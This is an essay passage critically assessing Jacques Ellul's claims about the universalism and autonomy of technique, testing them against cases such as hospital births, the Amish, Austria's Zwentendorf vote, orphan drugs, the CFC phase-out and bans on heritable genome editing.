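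Ellul also expected technique to triumph over Buddhism. In a 2025 report on religious change, the Pew Research Center estimated that the number of Buddhists fell by about 5%, from 343 million in 2010 to 324 million in 2020. Buddhism was the only major religion it found to be shrinking. This is evidence for Ellul, but the decline is far too small to be called a triumph of technique. Other religions do not fit the pattern. The number of Muslims grew by 347 million over the same decade, and about three-quarters of the world's people still identified with a religion.

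Headcounts may not measure what he had in mind, though. In the sequel, he predicts that religions will flourish as local colour. He thinks the real change is that people treat religion as a method. He says Westerners who take up Zen or yoga compare techniques and results, and would take a pill instead if it produced the same ecstasy as years of spiritual exercises. This is a shrewd description of some people, but Ellul gives no figures to show how many.

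### From chewing to childbirth

In its qualitative sense, universalism means that technique enters every activity. Ellul's examples include art and leisure, and in the sequel he adds speed reading, chewing, chairing a meeting and making love. About 25,000 small farmers in the Charente-Maritime were being brought into a scheme to keep their accounts by computer. Ellul concludes that no activity in the Western world is non-technical.

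Birth is among his most convincing cases. In the United States, 44% of births took place outside hospital in 1940 and only about 1% in 1969, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. Dying has changed in a similar way, with doctors and machines present where there used to be only family and perhaps a priest. People gained a great deal from both changes, and Ellul does not deny such gains. Far fewer mothers and babies die, for example.

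Ellul treats an activity as technical once experts have devised a technique for it. By his own definition, though, an activity becomes technical only when people consciously compare methods and look for the most efficient one. This happens in hospital births but not at most dinners. Somebody has certainly published a method for chewing, but almost nobody follows it, and most people who can read have never taken a course in speed reading.

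### A whole civilisation

Taking the two sides together, Ellul argues that technique was once one part of a civilisation, alongside religion, law and art, but is now the civilisation itself, and everything else has to fit inside it. In the sequel, he compares it to Christianity in the Middle Ages, when even activities with no visible connection to the Church took place in a Christian world. The comparison is helpful, but it also weakens his case. Medieval merchants lent money at interest and kings fought popes, so people can live inside a framework without obeying it.

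He also thinks technique now spreads differently from how it began. Heystee lists the five conditions that, in Ellul's account, happened to come together in the West around 1800: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to change, and a clear intention to develop technique. Governments elsewhere now set out to create such conditions. Ellul believes that once they start, however modestly, the process is irreversible and will continue until the whole society is technical.

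The Amish are a useful test of Ellul's claim that technique spreads everywhere. These North American Protestants live in the most technical society he knew, yet each community decides which devices to accept. Many share a telephone in a hut by the road but will not have one in the house. They are still a tiny minority and depend on their neighbours' hospitals and markets, but they aren't dying out. Their number rose from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024. They also pick techniques one by one, which counts against monism as well.

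### How much uniformity Ellul expected

Ellul thought countries would still differ after technique became universal. In the first book, he says that the best method varies with climate and country, so engineers who apply the same principles in Norway and Egypt should build different houses. In the sequel, he writes that "there is obviously no universality of modern society". He also rejects the hope that shared technology will bring peace. He points out that nationalism is much the same everywhere, yet it sets nations against one another. Technique likewise gives all countries a common scale on which to compare themselves, so they compete. The Chinese and Roman empires were too different to be rivals in that way.

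Differences can therefore survive only if they do "not interfere with the basic fact". Folk songs, costumes and marriage rites meet this condition. The claim is hard to test, since Ellul can call any surviving custom harmless. Customs that clearly do interfere make a better test. In Germany, one of the most industrialised countries in the world, most shops still close on Sundays. The constitution protects the day for rest and "spiritual improvement", and in 2009 the Constitutional Court struck down a Berlin law that let shops open on all four Sundays before Christmas. The court's reasons included religious freedom and family life, which count against a reply Ellul could make, that rested workers produce more.

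## Autonomy: independence from economics, politics, morals and individuals

The German court kept shops closed for the sake of worship and family life. Ellul's fifth characteristic, autonomy, implies that such reasons should make no lasting difference to technique. In the sequel, Ellul calls autonomy "the very condition of technological development".

Ellul begins with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch. Taylor treated a factory as a closed organism and left what it made, and why, out of its design. An engineer who thinks this way can speed up a production line without asking whether it makes ploughs or rifles. But the owner still decides which to make and can shut the factory, so it is independent only in its methods. To extend the idea to a whole society, Ellul has to show that nobody outside technique sets its purposes, which he tries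 to do one area of life at a time.

### Economics and politics

Ellul allows only two possibilities when a state interferes with a technique. If it interferes for sentimental or theoretical reasons, he says, the effect will be negative or nil. If it interferes for reasons of political technique, two techniques have simply combined.

In the sequel, Ellul explains why he expects so little of the state. Politicians depend on experts, so their decisions usually start with technicians. A state also seeks power, so it favours techniques that give it more. He mocks the many writers who want the state to control technology, asking whether they expect to staff the state with saints and martyrs. He says that when politicians do follow their own reasons, they generally cause a disaster, and gives the choice of oil over coal for heating as an example.

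Ellul also writes that in 1968 Peru asked Soviet experts how to mine the copper at Cuajone. They advised it to hire the Americans, who alone had the technology. He concludes that technical means count for more than ideology. The story does show that communist engineers could put engineering first. But Peru had also expropriated an American oil company for political reasons, and Ellul himself reports that its government then hesitated over the copper contract.

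It is hard to think of an event that could refute the dilemma. In November 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Ellul could call the vote's effect negative, since it stopped a technique and wasted a great deal of money. But then "negative" would mean only that a technique was stopped. And if the opponents won by skilful campaigning, he could call their victory a success for political technique. Events could, however, refute his claim that a political decision against a technological imperative is "ruinous for politics itself". Austria has gone without nuclear power for nearly half a century and is still a rich and stable democracy.

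On economics, Ellul argues mainly with Marxists. The French economist Benjamin Coriat had claimed in 1976 that firms adopt only the techniques that get more out of their workers. Ellul replied that technology had the same structure and effects in the Soviet Union. He grants that a lack of money can block techniques, but he denies that economics ever determines their direction.

Drugs for rare diseases are a good test of Ellul's claim that technique is independent of economics. In the ten years before 1983, American companies brought fewer than ten of these drugs to market, because so few patients would have bought them. Congress then offered tax credits and seven years without competition, and companies have since produced several hundred. Better science helped, but the companies had plainly avoided these diseases because there was no profit in them, and returned once the incentives made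 treatments profitable.

### Morals

Ellul claims that technicians accept no moral judgment from outside and that technique creates a morality of its own. These two claims need different evidence.

Ellul bases the claim about outsiders on the idea that morality deals with moral problems, while only technical criteria apply to technical ones. His evidence in the sequel is thin. He cites a 1961 French survey in which science students saw no value in philosophy and thought French lessons useful only for writing reports. But a student who dislikes philosophy classes may still refuse to build a weapon. He also quotes the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov, who said in 1963 that nothing could halt space research, but the Soviet Union gave up its attempt to land people on the Moon a little over a decade later.

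Another episode in the same chapter counts against Ellul. In 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. They resumed the work under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. Ellul mentions both events as cases of scientists who saw the consequences of their work and demanded a halt. These scientists judged their own research by the harm it might do and stopped, yet a few pages later he writes that technicians do not do this. He could point out that the halt was short.

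His claim that technique creates a morality is stronger. Technical work, he says, demands precision, seriousness, cooperation and, above all, hard work, and people come to judge one another by these virtues. The rules have force because breaking them has visible results. For example, a careless operator can stop a production line. He also quotes the biologist Jacques Monod, who in 1967 proposed an ethics that put objective knowledge above all other values, including human happiness. Few people share Monod's ethics, but many feel guilty about wasting time. Seventeenth-century Puritans felt that guilt too. None of this supports Ellul's claim in the first book that technicians are beyond good and evil. People who feel guilty about inefficiency have added a standard to their morals, and he does not show that it has replaced the others.

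### Individuals

Ellul argues that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy". According to him, a person now takes part in technical creation much as a coin does in a slot machine, starting the operation and doing nothing more. He expects engineers to remove people from technical operations wherever they can, because people get tired, become upset and make unpredictable choices. He notes that a tenth of all telephone calls went to wrong numbers because of human error. Where engineers cannot do without people, they need predictable ones. He describes the ideal jet pilot as a calm man of about thirty-five who flies his plane the way a good civil servant goes to the office.

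He also predicted in 1954 that the "electronic brain" would soon reach an intellectual power that people cannot. In the sequel, he dismisses talk of machines that live and think as "infantile anthropocentrism". The two statements are compatible if a machine can outperform people without thinking, but later developments better support the first. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AI systems now outdo specialists at a growing range of intellectual work.

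Yet better machines do not always replace people. Autopilots have been able to land aircraft for decades, but airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, largely because pilots, who can be a source of error, are also a safeguard against failures that no designer foresaw.

Ellul concedes that technique is not autonomous from physical and biological laws. His example, taken from the historian Sigfried Giedion, is the early attempts to mechanise bakeries. Dough is a living substance and ferments at its own pace, so the mechanised bakery needed extra stages and pauses, and the machines saved no time. They succeeded only after manufacturers had changed the bread and the public had got used to it. In 1961 researchers at Chorleywood in England removed most of the delay by mixing dough so intensely that it needed very little time to ferment, and most British bread is now made this way. This supports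 Ellul's view that engineers treat a natural limit as an obstacle to get round. He also says that technique must obey clock time, since machines that work together need a common timetable. But people draw up that timetable to make the machines efficient, so it is hardly an outside limit.

### Bent ends and a new sacred

Ellul argues that if technique is autonomous, people who use it for their own ends will find that the ends change and the technique does not. Samuel Matlack's *Confronting the Technological Society* (2014) applies this to standardised tests in American schools. Officials introduce a test to find out how much children are learning. Teachers then concentrate on what it measures, and higher scores replace learning as the aim. In 2015 Congress loosened the penalties for low scores but kept the annual tests, roughly as Ellul would have predicted.

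Ellul also argues that technique has become sacred. People used to feel that parts of the world were mysterious and should not be touched. Technique destroyed this feeling by turning everything into a means. But he believes that people cannot live without something sacred, so they transferred the feeling to technique itself. This would explain why so many people answer objections with "you can't stop progress", which Ellul takes to mean that everyone ought to join in. His argument is too strong as a claim about everybody, since many people in rich countries have distrusted nuclear power and genetically modified food for decades.

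### Three tensions in the text

Ellul writes that technique pursues no end, but some forty pages later he writes that every technical means conceals a finality that nobody can evade. These statements are compatible if "finality" means a built-in tendency to favour certain results. A school test, for example, has no purpose of its own, but it favours whatever examiners can mark easily, whether or not the school wanted that. Ellul supports this reading in the sequel, where he writes that the system "has no intention and no objective".

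He also writes that politics does not condition technical progress, although earlier in the chapter he calls the state the deciding factor in atomic research. This conflict is harder to resolve. In the sequel, he answers that outside influences are always secondary because they only obstruct, divert or adapt a development already under way. But if the state decided when physicists got their reactors and bombs, and how many, it is odd to call its influence secondary.

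Finally, Ellul calls technique self-sufficient but admits that it would not exist without money and human motives. His best defence is to distinguish what a process needs from what directs it. A car needs petrol, but the petrol does not determine the route. This defence fails for the drugs for rare diseases, because money helped direct their development.

### CFCs and edited embryos

If technique is autonomous, people should not be able to stop a useful technique for long on non-technical grounds. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that were very useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later to phase them out. Apart from minor exceptions, rich countries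 stopped making them by 1996 and the rest by 2010. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Ellul would probably reply, as he does in the first book, that people who reject one technique have to replace it with another. That is largely what happened. Chemical companies turned to substitutes, including hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too.

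But this reply does not show that technique is autonomous, because it leaves out who decided on the replacement. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, had identified possible substitutes in the 1970s. It stopped the work around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them unless the law required it, and resumed it in 1986, when new rules looked likely. Governments therefore had a large part in deciding which technique the companies developed, and they acted to protect health and the environment rather than to improve refrigeration.

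Heritable human genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

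These bans exist partly because editing can cause unintended changes, and Ellul would count safety as a technical reason. If governments lift the bans once the method is reliable, the case will support his argument that technique is autonomous. American start-ups were already raising money to develop the method in 2025. But safety cannot be the whole explanation, because a Council of Europe convention prohibited heritable changes in 1997, long before anyone had a practical way of making them. The availability of an alternative, embryo screening, cannot fully explain the bans either. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can use screening, but a few cannot produce an unaffected embryo, and most of the bans apply to them too.

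### What readers have taken autonomy to mean

The dispute over autonomy began before the English translation appeared. In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopædia Britannica* sponsored a conference on technology in Santa Barbara, California. Ellul did not attend but sent an essay arguing that technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could still govern individual technologies. According to Matlack, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul turned technology into "a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought Ellul's concept of technique was too broad. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, blamed Ellul's pessimism on a diet of printed paper. Ong's and Piel's complaints are connected because the more activities Ellul counts as technique, the more of human life he must treat as beyond human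 control.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner took the idea more seriously in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He points out that for Immanuel Kant a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself. To call technology autonomous is therefore to say that it no longer follows human will, the outside law one would expect to govern it. Winner thinks critics often overlook Ellul's distinction between particular choices, such as which research to fund, and the course of technique as a whole.

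Winner also looks at the living machines of nineteenth- and twentieth-century fiction and finds that their life is really human life. People put their own abilities into devices and then experience them as alien. This makes autonomy a condition that people have got themselves into, not a power that machines acquired. He takes seriously an objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, who wrote that "men may be captives, but only of other men". Melman feared that talk of runaway weapons would distract from the officials who order them. His objection is good where those officials can be named, but less useful where a result comes from thousands of separate decisions.

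Whether Ellul was a technological determinist depends on the definition. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1994), reserves the term for the view that technology and the laws of nature allow society only one future. He argues that accounts like Ellul's do not qualify, because they describe what happens when people put efficiency above their other values, which is a social norm that people can change. This reading fits Ellul's denial of fatalism in his foreword, but not his statement, in the pages on autonomy, that our desires can change nothing once we use technique.

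Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, proposes a different reading, based on the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which technology is a self-referential system, independent of people and the rest of society. In Luhmann's theory, such a system can respond to outside demands only in its own terms. When neighbours complain that an engine ruins their sleep, for example, engineers have to turn the complaint into a limit in decibels. But if the engineers then build a quieter engine, the neighbours have still changed the technology.

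The philosopher Andrew Feenberg uses changes like this to argue for democratic control of technology. In *Questioning Technology* (1999), he argues that engineering principles usually leave several workable designs, and that social interests determine which ones people build. His examples include steamboat boilers, whose explosions killed more than 2,000 Americans before Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852. Boilermakers adapted their designs, and engineers now treat those safety features as part of what a boiler is. Feenberg also describes how AIDS patients in the 1980s won a say in how doctors tested new drugs.

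Ellul answers proposals of this kind in the sequel, where he discusses a French scientist who listed seven questions that citizens would have to answer before they could judge energy policy. Ellul objects that energy is only one of dozens of such issues, and nobody has time to study them all. Citizens who did study them would find that the experts disagree. This is a strong objection to asking everyone to vote on everything, but it is weaker against Feenberg's example, since the AIDS patients only had to master one subject and had every reason to do so.

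### How independent Ellul thought technique was

In the sequel, Ellul complains that some readers had taken autonomy to be absolute. He compares technique to a sovereign state, which is constrained by other states but is still very different from a colony. He accepts that economic crises and political decisions can hold technique back. He also writes that no technology, "however autonomous it may be", can develop outside an economic, political and intellectual context. But he insists that politics loses whenever it conflicts with technique.

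Matlack suggests a gentler reading of Ellul's most extreme statements, as deliberate exaggerations that show where our fascination with technique would lead. But he admits that readers often cannot tell whether Ellul is describing society or following an idea to its logical end. In later essays, Ellul called for an "ethics of nonpower", under which people would agree not to do everything they are able to do. He would have had no reason to propose this if he had thought people had no control over technique.

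Ellul did not believe that technique was a conscious agent. He says that people grant technique its autonomy by treating whatever is technical as legitimate, and that this autonomy does not come from a struggle between two gods called Morality and Technology. But he meant more than a figure of speech. Technique can still constrain the people who grant it autonomy, just as a sovereign state can imprison the people whose acceptance it depends on.
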